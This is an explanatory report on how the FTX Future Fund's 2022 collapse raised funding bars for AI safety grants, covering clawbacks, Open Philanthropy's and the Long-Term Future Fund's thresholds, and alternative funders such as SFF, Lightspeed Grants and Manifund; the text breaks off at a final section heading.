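# How the FTX collapse raised funding bars for AI safety projects

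## What the FTX Future Fund paid for and what its collapse removed

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including, in the worst case, human extinction. Some of it takes place inside AI companies and universities. In 2022, small nonprofits and independent researchers did much of the rest, and they depended on grants from a handful of philanthropic funders. Most of these funders came out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of spending time and money that do the most good. They called such grants longtermist because the grants were meant to protect the long-run future. The label also covers work against pandemics and spending on the movement's own growth.

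One of the funders was the Future Fund, the longtermist grant programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund stopped paying grants, and the remaining funders soon raised their standards for approving proposals. How much of that change FTX caused depends partly on how much the fund had been giving to AI safety, which was a good deal less than the headline figures suggest.

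### The other funders

The largest was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna finance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants that the technology investor Jaan Tallinn mostly pays for. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected donations and made small grants, often to individuals. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a count based on the funders' grant databases and last updated in January 2025, gives a sense of the scale:

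| Funder | Median AI safety grant | Average AI safety grant | AI safety spending in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $257,000 | $1.67 million | about $46 million |
| SFF (including Lightspeed Grants) | $100,000 | $274,000 | about $30 million |
| LTFF | $25,000 | not given | about $4.3 million |

These sources were less independent than they appear in the table. About 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, and about half from direct donations. The field was also small. McAleese cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruist donors in 2019. A single new donor with $100 million a year to give, even if only part of it went to AI, could change what work people thought they could get paid for.

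### What the Future Fund paid for

The fund opened in late February 2022 with Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, as chief executive. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and three colleagues made large contributions. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million in grants that year and "in principle" up to $1 billion.

The Future Fund's staff wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly. They held an open call that gave anyone three weeks to apply. They also ran a regranting programme, in which chosen individuals, called regrantors, each got a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars and picked the projects to fund. Staff screened each pick mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The programme began with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. Staff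 also made grants directly.

The FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June 2022, according to its only detailed public accounts of that year's giving (FTX Future Fund, 2022). AI was the largest category by number, with 76 grants, but received only $20 million, or 15% of the money. Regrantors made 60 of the AI grants, 15 came from the open call, and staff made one.

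The largest AI grant named in the accounts is $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of language models. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, got $1.5 million for work on alignment theory (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). The ML Safety Scholars Program got up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students over a summer. The fund also made many small grants, including $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students, mainly in AI safety. The small grants were a very small share of the money, but they mattered a great deal to people trying to enter the field, because regrantors were finding people whom the fund's staff, by their own account, would mostly not have known about.

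The open call funded 69 of more than 1,700 applications, about 4%. That rate is a poor guide to how good a proposal had to be, because it mostly reflects who applied. A large majority of applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and staff rejected them quickly. First reviewers thought a fifth of the applications were worth fairly close consideration, and the fund paid for 18% of those.

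McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, which would be slightly more than SFF gave in all of 2023. The fund's own figure is $20 million, but its accounts stop in mid-June, which explains some of the gap. However, Fortune (2022) reported total awards of $160 million by 1 September, only $28 million more than in June. If AI had kept its 15% share, it would have received about $4 million of that increase, bringing its total to $24 million. To reach $32 million, it would have needed over 40% of the new money.

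That could have happened, but it seems likelier that part of the difference arose because the fund filed some relevant grants under other headings. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum where many alignment researchers publish, got $2 million that cannot have been in the AI category, because the only AI grant staff made was for $5 million. The New York Times also counted about $30 million for AI safety, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, though both counts may come from the same grants database. So the figure of $20 million by June is well supported, and about $30 million by the end of summer is reasonable on a broader definition. McAleese warns that even this may be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants it listed.

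### The bankruptcy and what went with it

In November 2022 the news outlet CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, much of which FTX had already spent, invested or given away. The company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters report, dates the announcement of the fund team's resignation to the same day. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund* says the team resigned a day earlier and doubted both that the fund could honour its commitments and that its money was legitimate. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions in customer funds, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

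Some recipients lost money they had been counting on within weeks. ABI mentions researchers at leading universities whose promised grants never arrived. The total for unpaid grants is uncertain, but it is probably well below the roughly $160 million in undisbursed commitments that Longterm Wiki gives. Fortune reported the same number for everything the fund had awarded by September, and recipients had already received and spent a good part of that.

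Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. A bankrupt company's estate collects what it can for creditors, and it can demand back money that the company gave away before it failed, which is called a clawback. Having spent the money on honest charitable work does not guarantee protection. A 1998 US statute protects some donations by individuals, but commenters replying to Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, noted that it does not cover corporate donors or transfers meant to defraud creditors. McAleese left grants made after 1 August out of his estimate on the ground that recipients had to return many of them. But the estate's complaint against Lightcone listed transfers from 3 March 2022 onwards, so almost everything the fund had ever paid out was open to clawback.

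Lightcone had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent nearly all of it by the time of the collapse. Habryka says that Lightcone offered the FTX estate a large share of its remaining assets, and that the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and sued. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reports that Lightcone returned around half of its FTX money and spent another 15% of the original sum on legal fees. Tallinn and an affiliated company advanced $1.7 million towards the settlement. In exchange, Tallinn expected to pay only half of what SFF later recommended for Lightcone, until the amount withheld reached $1.29 million. The settlement therefore sent a surviving funder's money to FTX's creditors and reduced Lightcone's later grants.

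The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, had an easier time because it had spent little of its $1.25 million grant. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) concluded that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The center set the money aside and returned it in 2024, less legal and administrative expenses. It could afford to do this because other supporters were willing to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's grant database entry *Alignment Research Center* lists a general support grant of exactly $1.25 million in November 2022 but does not mention FTX.

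The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, announced that it had also returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, settled for $26.8 million. Longterm Wiki describes this as all the funds it had received, while a commenter in Habryka's thread specifies all the funds it received in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the estate also sought a subpoena for information about at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the Center for AI Safety.

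The claims continued even though customers were due to get their money. A judge approved FTX's repayment plan in October 2024, and Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024) reported that 98% of customers could expect payment within 60 days of the plan taking effect. In February 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware was still considering a suit against another nonprofit, the Goodly Institute, in its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026).

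The collapse also removed money that nobody had yet promised. In March 2022 *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* projected total longtermist giving from rough assumptions. It assumed that Open Philanthropy would grow to about $1 billion a year, with a fifth going to longtermist causes, and that other donors would add a fifth to that longtermist amount. The total would be about $240 million a year, which even the Future Fund's minimum of $100 million would have raised by about 40%. At the 15% share that AI had in June, the fund's launch targets imply between $15 million and $150 million a year for AI safety, though the upper end was only ever a possibility.

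People made commitments based on such expectations, which led to losses beyond clawbacks and unpaid grants. Lightcone Infrastructure bought a $16.5 million hotel in Berkeley to turn into a conference campus, and the sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy. FTX had not given Lightcone a grant for the campus, but it had encouraged the organisation to expand aggressively, and the original plan assumed donors would cover a shortfall of about $1 million a year.

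### The Anthropic stake was an investment

Early coverage often gave a much larger number. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites the New York Times finding that FTX and its associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. FTX received shares in return, which passed to the bankruptcy estate. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026), the estate sold them to other investors in two steps in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion. The estate therefore had no need to take money back from Anthropic. Counting the $500 million as lost safety funding would overstate the damage more than fifteenfold.

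### What a funding bar is

The funding bar is the lowest quality, or value for money, at which a funder will still approve a grant. In practice it is inexact. Open Philanthropy wrote in November 2022 that it had no precise formal definition, only guidance to its staff on which requests to fund generously, consider carefully or reject.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and five proposals, A to E. It scores each proposal from 0 to 10 on how much good it expects per dollar, then funds them from the highest score down until the money runs out.

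| Proposal | Score | Cost | Budget $600,000 | Budget $300,000 | Budget $600,000, two new proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | $200,000 | funded | funded | funded |
| B | 8 | $100,000 | funded | funded | funded |
| C | 6 | $200,000 | funded | rejected | rejected |
| D | 5 | $100,000 | funded | rejected | rejected |
| E | 3 | $100,000 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| F | 9 | $200,000 | not yet submitted | not yet submitted | funded |
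| G | 8 | $100,000 | not yet submitted | not yet submitted | funded |
| **Funding bar** | | | **5** | **8** | **8** |

With its full budget, the funder pays for A, B, C and D. D is the marginal grant, the one the funder would drop first if it had slightly less money, so D's score of 5 is the bar. If the budget halves, the funder can pay for only A and B, and the bar rises to 8. If the full budget returns but two strong newcomers, F and G, also apply, the bar is again 8, even though the funder is spending as much as it did at first.

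The applicants behind C and D cannot tell these situations apart, because in both they wrote the same proposal, got the same score, and were rejected when they would once have received a grant. An outsider can do a little better by looking at total spending, which is $300,000 in one case and $600,000 in the other.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, so the collapse raised its bar by sending it more applicants, like F and G. A fall in its own assets worked like the budget cut. You can't tell from total spending where new applicants came from. The bar would be 8 whether F and G were projects that the Future Fund had abandoned or came from people new to AI safety who had never heard of the fund.

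## How Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund raised their bars

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants in November 2022, as FTX was failing, and hoped the pause would last about a month. Staff still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear whatever bar they settled on. They also honoured existing commitments and paid what core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. Future Fund grantees could ask for help too, but they would compete with everyone else.

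Holden Karnofsky, who led the longtermist grantmaking, used the pause to work out where to set the new bar. The pause ended around the turn of the year, and Karnofsky explained the result at the end of January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders. If they could make only one of two grants, the one they would choose ranked higher. They sometimes split a grant into slices, because the first $1 million given to a project may do much more good than the next million. Team leads ranked their own grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leads. The rankings relied on rough impact estimates and a lot of intuition.

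With the list in hand, Karnofsky could take any budget and see which grants would have made the cut. To choose a budget, he asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. If capital earns a return of r a year after inflation, and a funder spends the same real amount at the end of every year, the share of the initial capital it can spend annually for n years is:

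r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At a 5% return, a foundation can spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or about 5.5% for 50. With $1 billion, that is about $80 million or $55 million a year. The gap is fairly small because returns pay for most of the early spending under either plan. The foundation earns $50 million in the first year, so even the faster plan reduces its capital by only $30 million.

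Karnofsky picked a bar at which spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. Assuming the same 5% return, the starting rate would be near 4% of capital, which is less than the capital would earn. Open Philanthropy therefore probably could have afforded a lower bar in 2023. Karnofsky held money back because he expected good proposals to grow faster than the available capital for a few years. A commenter on the November announcement had pointed out that a funder who expects its bar to fall should lower it immediately. By the same logic, a funder who expects stronger competition later should be stricter now, provided the forecast is right.

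In principle, Karnofsky would have preferred to estimate each grant's value per dollar and compare it with the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but he did not trust the results enough to override the informal method.

### What still qualified

Karnofsky divided the ranked grants into tiers, with tier 1 the best. Staff would now fund anything at least as good as the weakest tier-4 grants. They could also fund tier 5 under some conditions, for example if a proposal took little time to investigate and they kept in mind that they might stop funding that tier later.

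About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over the 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70% tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's point estimate for the share that still qualified was 55%, which amounts to assuming that half of the tier-5 money would qualify. These are shares of dollars and don't measure what fraction of grantees would have missed out.

He did not think the other 45% had been bad grants. He attributed the higher bar to the decline in other funding and to growth in the longtermist and AI alignment communities. In November he had also cited the fall in Meta's share price, which had reduced Open Philanthropy's capital. He cautioned then that published estimates of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth understated the money available, partly because they left out money already in foundations.

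Karnofsky nevertheless expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise. If spending stayed flat and only 55% of the old portfolio qualified, the other 45% of the budget would go to proposals that Open Philanthropy had not been funding. When asked about renewals, he said he expected to end more grants than usual, but that staff generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

Applicants had little way of knowing where they stood because Karnofsky's announcement did not list which past grants were in each tier. Some readers asked him to publish the list, and people from several organisations, including Lightcone, said they would be happy to have their own tiers made public. Others worried that readers would take a tier as a judgment of a whole organisation when staff had only ranked one grant.

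### The Long-Term Future Fund's scores

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a numerical bar. Linch Zhang, one of its managers, and Caleb Parikh, who ran its parent organisation EA Funds, explained the system in the fund's August 2023 post on marginal grants. One manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average exceeded a threshold. In principle, zero meant the grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant it would do harm.

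The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. By August 2023 it was 2.9. Fund managers scored proposals carefully only near the threshold and mostly used the score to express how likely a grant was to deserve funding, so the rise from 2.0 to 2.9 doesn't mean that a proposal had to be 45% better.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) calculated in *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, that the bar set at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared this bar. Of 100 proposals good enough to be funded in early 2022, about 72 would have passed the new bar, and about 43 would also have avoided the hold. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that the applicants of 2023 resembled those of 2022,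 and Zhang and Parikh thought the later ones were better on average.

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) attributes the LTFF's increase at the end of 2022 to a fall in the total money available for longtermist projects. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, had estimated the new bar from funding gaps across the whole field. The LTFF was not yet short of cash, but if good projects elsewhere were losing their funding, a weak grant had become a worse use of money. The later increases, including the one to 2.9, came from the fund's own shortage of cash.

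### Why the fund ran short

The LTFF had grown quickly. It received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34, for about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263, for about $9.1 million. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) wrote that the FTX collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, with more at stake. But the growth started before the collapse. Applications averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021 and 69 a month in 2022, when the Future Fund was open for most of the year. They reached 90 a month in early 2023, and the collapse may explain some of that last rise, but not the earlier doubling.

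From March to May 2023 the LTFF spent about $1 million a month. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserves, roughly one month of spending, so it put grants on hold. It did not reliably tell the people affected. One person who had applied at the end of April commented on the forum version of the April 2023 report that they had emailed twice without getting a reply. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails.

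Donations had fallen while applications rose. Zhang and Parikh thought much of the fall was likely due to FTX's collapse, because other longtermist organisations now had larger funding gaps and were competing for the same donors. They also blamed poor returns on technology stocks and cryptocurrency, which had left some donors with less to give.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy stopped giving the LTFF a fixed grant. Instead, for six months from August 2023, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Parikh, writing for EA Funds, said that he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener on a clearly independent fund since the Future Fund closed. With an independent fund, small projects would depend less on one funder, and people might feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal, who worked for both organisations, would step down as chair.

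Claire Zabel, who oversaw community-building grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the match was meant to amplify other donors' judgment and should not necessarily be read as a strong endorsement of the fund. One commenter suggested that the LTFF might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's raised bar, which is possible, but neither organisation gave that as a reason. Zabel also said that the fund had often supported projects that seemed valuable and that her own team had not come across.

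Matching left the LTFF more exposed in the short run. If few people donated, Open Philanthropy's contribution would shrink too.

### What each budget would buy

Zhang and Parikh wanted to show donors what additional donations would fund, rather than the fund's most impressive grants. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. The two then picked applications at random from each budget range, and Zhang altered and combined them into fictional examples.

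| Budget for six months | Threshold | An example of what the additional money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to investigate new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months' stipend for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent machine learning graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
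| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's stipend for a computer science PhD to change research direction, after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Travel to a conference for a PhD student whose research the managers did not think particularly impactful ($2,000) |

The threshold of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels. At that threshold, the LTFF was turning down some proposals like the safety evaluations project, and losing those is more worrying than losing the grants further down the table.

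The $7.5 million row also shows how much the pool of applicants had changed. Going back to the 2.0 threshold for six months would have cost more than the fund had ever spent in six months when 2.0 was its threshold, because there had not been enough proposals above it then. Even with its old income intact, the fund would have had to raise more money or raise its bar.

### The fundraising appeal

On 29 August 2023, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh published *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, an appeal for money for the LTFF and its sister fund for effective altruism projects. They wanted the LTFF to spend $1 million a month on grants for six months, the rate that matched the 2.5 threshold. With $200,000 for operating costs, the budget came to $6.2 million.

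They expected about $700,000 in donations without an appeal. Open Philanthropy's match would triple this to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Donors could close the gap by giving about $2 million more. The first $1.05 million would bring in another $2.1 million in matching funds before the match ran out, and donors would have to cover the rest themselves.

Several LTFF managers argued that the marginal grants were unusually good. Lawrence Chan, who had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them, many more than the fund could afford. Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best opportunities he had seen there. Many of the applicants were participants in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and needed money to continue their projects. The managers had some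 reason to be enthusiastic because they were asking for donations to their own fund. But Habryka also said he was unsure about the value of giving the LTFF more than about $2 million, which makes his praise more credible.

Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. A commenter found this implausible because many grants were stipends lasting 6 to 12 months, so the LTFF could pay half up front and the rest once larger donors arrived. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, replied that the extra money would pay for additional projects and that promising delayed payments would cause many problems. Parikh described his figure as mostly a gut impression, so it's better evidence of how urgent the managers felt the shortage was than of how much less useful the money would be after a delay.

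By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching. This was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half the target. It would cover everything at the $1 million level and about half of the additional projects at the $5 million level. By mid-November donors had given about $1.28 million of the $1.75 million needed to use up the match, and on 21 December Zhang announced that they had given the rest.

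### Where the bar went next

The fund's bar peaked around September 2023. By spring 2024 it had returned to roughly its early-2023 level, according to Zhang and colleagues. So new donations reversed the increase caused by the cash shortage, but the fund did not return to its standard from before FTX collapsed.

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and 19.3% between May 2023 and March 2024. An increase in irrelevant applications doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop, because leaving out applications that managers rejected without a full evaluation makes the fall even steeper, from 50% to 23.7%.

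The LTFF raised its bar, and its average monthly payments also fell by more than a third, from about $760,000 in the earlier period to $490,000 in the later one. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had planned to raise its bar without spending less.

In November 2023 Parikh published fictionalised versions of applications that the fund had narrowly rejected for lack of money. In one, a British think-tank fellow in Washington asked for $10,000 for an immigration lawyer to help get the green card that most US national security jobs require. The fellow already had informal job offers from the government. Another applicant asked for $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. The fund told a commenter that proposals just above the bar looked much the same.

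The LTFF became stricter about mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of AI models, because the field had more money, not because of a shortage. Other funders and employers had become more interested in it, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to encourage work on other approaches.

In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund announced a return to fixed application rounds, partly to reconsider its funding threshold. It thought there were many more promising projects than before, but that money for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible over the previous year. Its late-2024 list of borderline grants included $25,000 for an international lawyer to finish a book on AI governance for Yale University Press, and $6,000 for an engineer to do interpretability research at weekends. Some of these applicants have stronger records than those in the 2023 examples, but the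 lists are fictionalised and too short to show whether the bar had moved.

### The fund closes

The LTFF closed in August 2026, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that AI safety had few other funders when the LTFF started, but that several now made large numbers of grants. He and the other managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders give money together. Parikh did not cite FTX or a lack of money as a reason for closing.

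Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field, because grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers for this reason, but handling many small applications takes dedicated staff.

Parikh's last reason was the caution of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy advocacy, carried extra legal or reputational risk for the centre, so he found himself limiting what he would consider. He thought the caution was reasonable, but he did not want to keep working within it.

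About $3.7 million remained. The managers decided to spend roughly $2.8 million on existing applications and other longtermist projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, and to give $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. One advantage, Parikh wrote, was that they could spend the money without significantly lowering their bar.

The new fund has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications at any time, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Parikh did not give the new fund the LTFF's name because he thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Giving What We Can took a similar view in *Effective Altruism Funds* and did not carry over its 2023 recommendation of the LTFF to the new fund.

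Lundin's team is planning for a shortage of organisations, rather than a shortage of money like the one in 2023. In its launch announcement, EA Funds predicted that far more philanthropic money would soon reach AI safety and that too few organisations would be ready to use it.

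## Where applicants turned: SFF, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund

Applicants whom Open Philanthropy or the LTFF turned down in 2023 could try the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and two newcomers, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund. Together the three committed about $44 million that year, more than twice what SFF had given in 2022. But most of the growth seems to have come from Jaan Tallinn, who was already SFF's main funder before FTX failed.

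### The S-Process

SFF divides its money by a method it calls the S-Process, short for simulation process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used it in the second half of 2023 roughly as follows:

1. Six evaluators read the applications. For each project, an evaluator states how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The first dollars usually do the most good, and beyond some point more money is worth nothing.
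2. Each funder rates the evaluators in the same way, stating how much they value letting each one direct the next dollar.
3. An algorithm lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum to the project whose next dollar they value most, given what it has already received.
4. The evaluators vote on which projects to discuss, argue about them and revise their numbers. The funders can then adjust the final amounts.

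Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally. To keep the example short, each turn moves $100,000, which is much more than in the real process. They value the next $100,000 like this:

| Evaluator | Project P, first $100,000 | Project P, second $100,000 | Project Q, first $100,000 | Project R, first $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

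Ana goes first and gives P $100,000. Ben would have done the same, but he values a second $100,000 for P at only 5, so he funds R. On the last turn Ana funds Q, because she values that at 8 and more money for P at 6. Each project gets $100,000.

If the funder had averaged the scores instead, P would have received $200,000 and Q the rest, leaving nothing for R. The LTFF averaged its managers' scores, so a project they disagreed about could easily miss its threshold. In the S-Process, one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded. SFF therefore has no single funding bar comparable to the LTFF's 2.9, and some projects the LTFF rejected had a real chance with SFF, even if SFF was no more generous overall.

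### SFF's totals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a forecast before each round and a total afterwards. Most of the figures below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Round | Forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $5–10 million | $8.06 million |
| Second half of 2022 | $8 million | $10 million |
| First half of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million |
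| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million, including $9.62 million through Lightspeed |
| 2024, main round | $5–15 million | $19.86 million |
| 2024, AI hardware safeguards | $1–4 million | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2022) set a deadline of 30 August, more than two months before FTX's bankruptcy. The round therefore can't show a rush of applicants from FTX, even though SFF planned to pay out the money by the end of November. The first half of 2023 is the better test, and SFF gave twice its forecast in that period.

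The timing fits a response to FTX, but it also fits the surge of interest in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. SFF beat its forecasts by a wide margin again in 2025, when there was no comparable collapse, so exceeding a forecast is weak evidence that Tallinn was making up for the loss of the Future Fund.

Of the total for the second half of 2023, Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million. SFF's own evaluators recommended $9.16 million, slightly less than SFF had given in the second half of 2022. The other $2.51 million consisted of a direct grant from Tallinn to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the amount by which speculation grants, which trusted individuals approve before a round ends, exceeded what the evaluators later recommended.

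Tallinn was the only funder in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts about $29 million of that year's recommendations as going to AI. But $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The pledges were partly meant to make recipients less dependent on SFF.

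For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Of this, $6 million to $12 million was for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so a larger SFF budget doesn't necessarily mean more for AI safety. SFF also requires independent researchers to find a charity to receive the money for them, which is an obstacle for the sort of people who used to get small Future Fund grants.

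### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023 with a budget of $5 million and Tallinn as its main funder. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed grants for both SFF and the LTFF, thought applicants had to fill in needlessly complicated forms and then wait months, often without news. Donors made the delays worse by waiting to see whether someone else would pay first.

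Habryka wanted the Lightspeed application to take one or two hours. People could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million and would hear back within 60 days, or within 14 if they chose a faster option. But the faster option had limited capacity, and in late July Lightcone told more than 200 applicants who had chosen it that quick grants had ended and that their applications would be decided in the full round, probably in mid-August.

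Lightspeed received about 600 applications and recommended grants to 95 recipients, roughly one for every six applications. The median grant was about $55,000, and many of the recipients were individuals. Lightspeed split the money into two tranches. The first was about $5.7 million, close to the original budget of $5 million, and the second added about $4 million. More than two dozen recipients were only in the second tranche and would probably have got nothing if the budget hadn't grown.

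If all 600 applicants had received the median grant, the total would have been about $33 million, so most were going to be disappointed even with the budget nearly doubled. The number of applications doesn't show how many were good, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth heard that far more had met a basic standard than the round could fund.

The Nonlinear Network, which circulated a common application among AI safety donors, drew roughly 500 applications in 2023. Adding the two counts could count some projects twice, because people could send the same project to both. Habryka also told someone waiting to hear from the LTFF that it was reasonable to apply to Lightspeed at the same time.

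### Manifund and the Timaeus grant

Manifund grew out of Manifold, a prediction-market company that had raised its first investment after an offer from a Future Fund regrantor. In 2023, Manifund copied the Future Fund's regranting model. In its review of that year, Manifund cited slow grant decisions after FTX's collapse as one reason for doing so.

Manifund launched with 14 regrantors, who had $50,000 to $400,000 each and about $2 million in total. It compared this with the Future Fund, which it said had distributed roughly $100 million in six months, though that figure probably includes the fund's other grants and investments as well as its regranting. Manifund paid out about $1.6 million for AI safety in 2023, or 5% to 8% of the $20 million to $30 million that the Future Fund gave to AI safety in 2022.

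Manifund publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons. It expected most grants to take less than two weeks, but some regrantors were too busy to look for projects, and much of the money for the larger budgets was still unspent near the end of 2023. Then several regrantors at once recommended grants that added up to more money than Manifund had, so it had to reject two grants it would have approved at another time.

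Manifund is proudest of a grant that went to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues in August 2023. They wanted to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing as a research agenda. This field studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, especially at phase transitions, when the network changes abruptly. Four regrantors gave $143,200, including $100,000 from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland and could judge the team better than most donors could.

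Richardson (2025) reports in *What makes a good "regrant"?* that this was the team's first research funding, and that Hoogland said it let them start months earlier. The team founded the research group Timaeus, for which SFF's evaluators recommended $426,000 later in 2023 and Lightspeed recommended another $29,400. SFF recommended $276,000 more in 2025. By 2026 Timaeus had merged with Resolution and secured $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the funder's largest AI safety grant to date.

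In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund valued the first grant as if it had been a stake in a start-up. The $143,200 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting since 2023. But the size of the later grant mostly reflects what Coefficient Giving expects from the merged organisation, so it doesn't show what the first grant caused. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have found other money, in which case Manifund gave it a head start of some months. That is a much smaller claim than a 53-fold return, though the grant may still have been an excellent use of the money.

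Other regrants did less to help projects that nobody else would fund. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his regranting budget to a publication the center was starting. Richardson expected the project to be good but thought donors could have given to the center directly. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example.

In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund wanted to raise at least another $2 million for 2026, and ideally $5 million. It argued that AI safety funding was growing faster than foundations could hire and train grantmakers, and that part-time regrantors could fill some of the gap.

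### Did projects move from the Future Fund?

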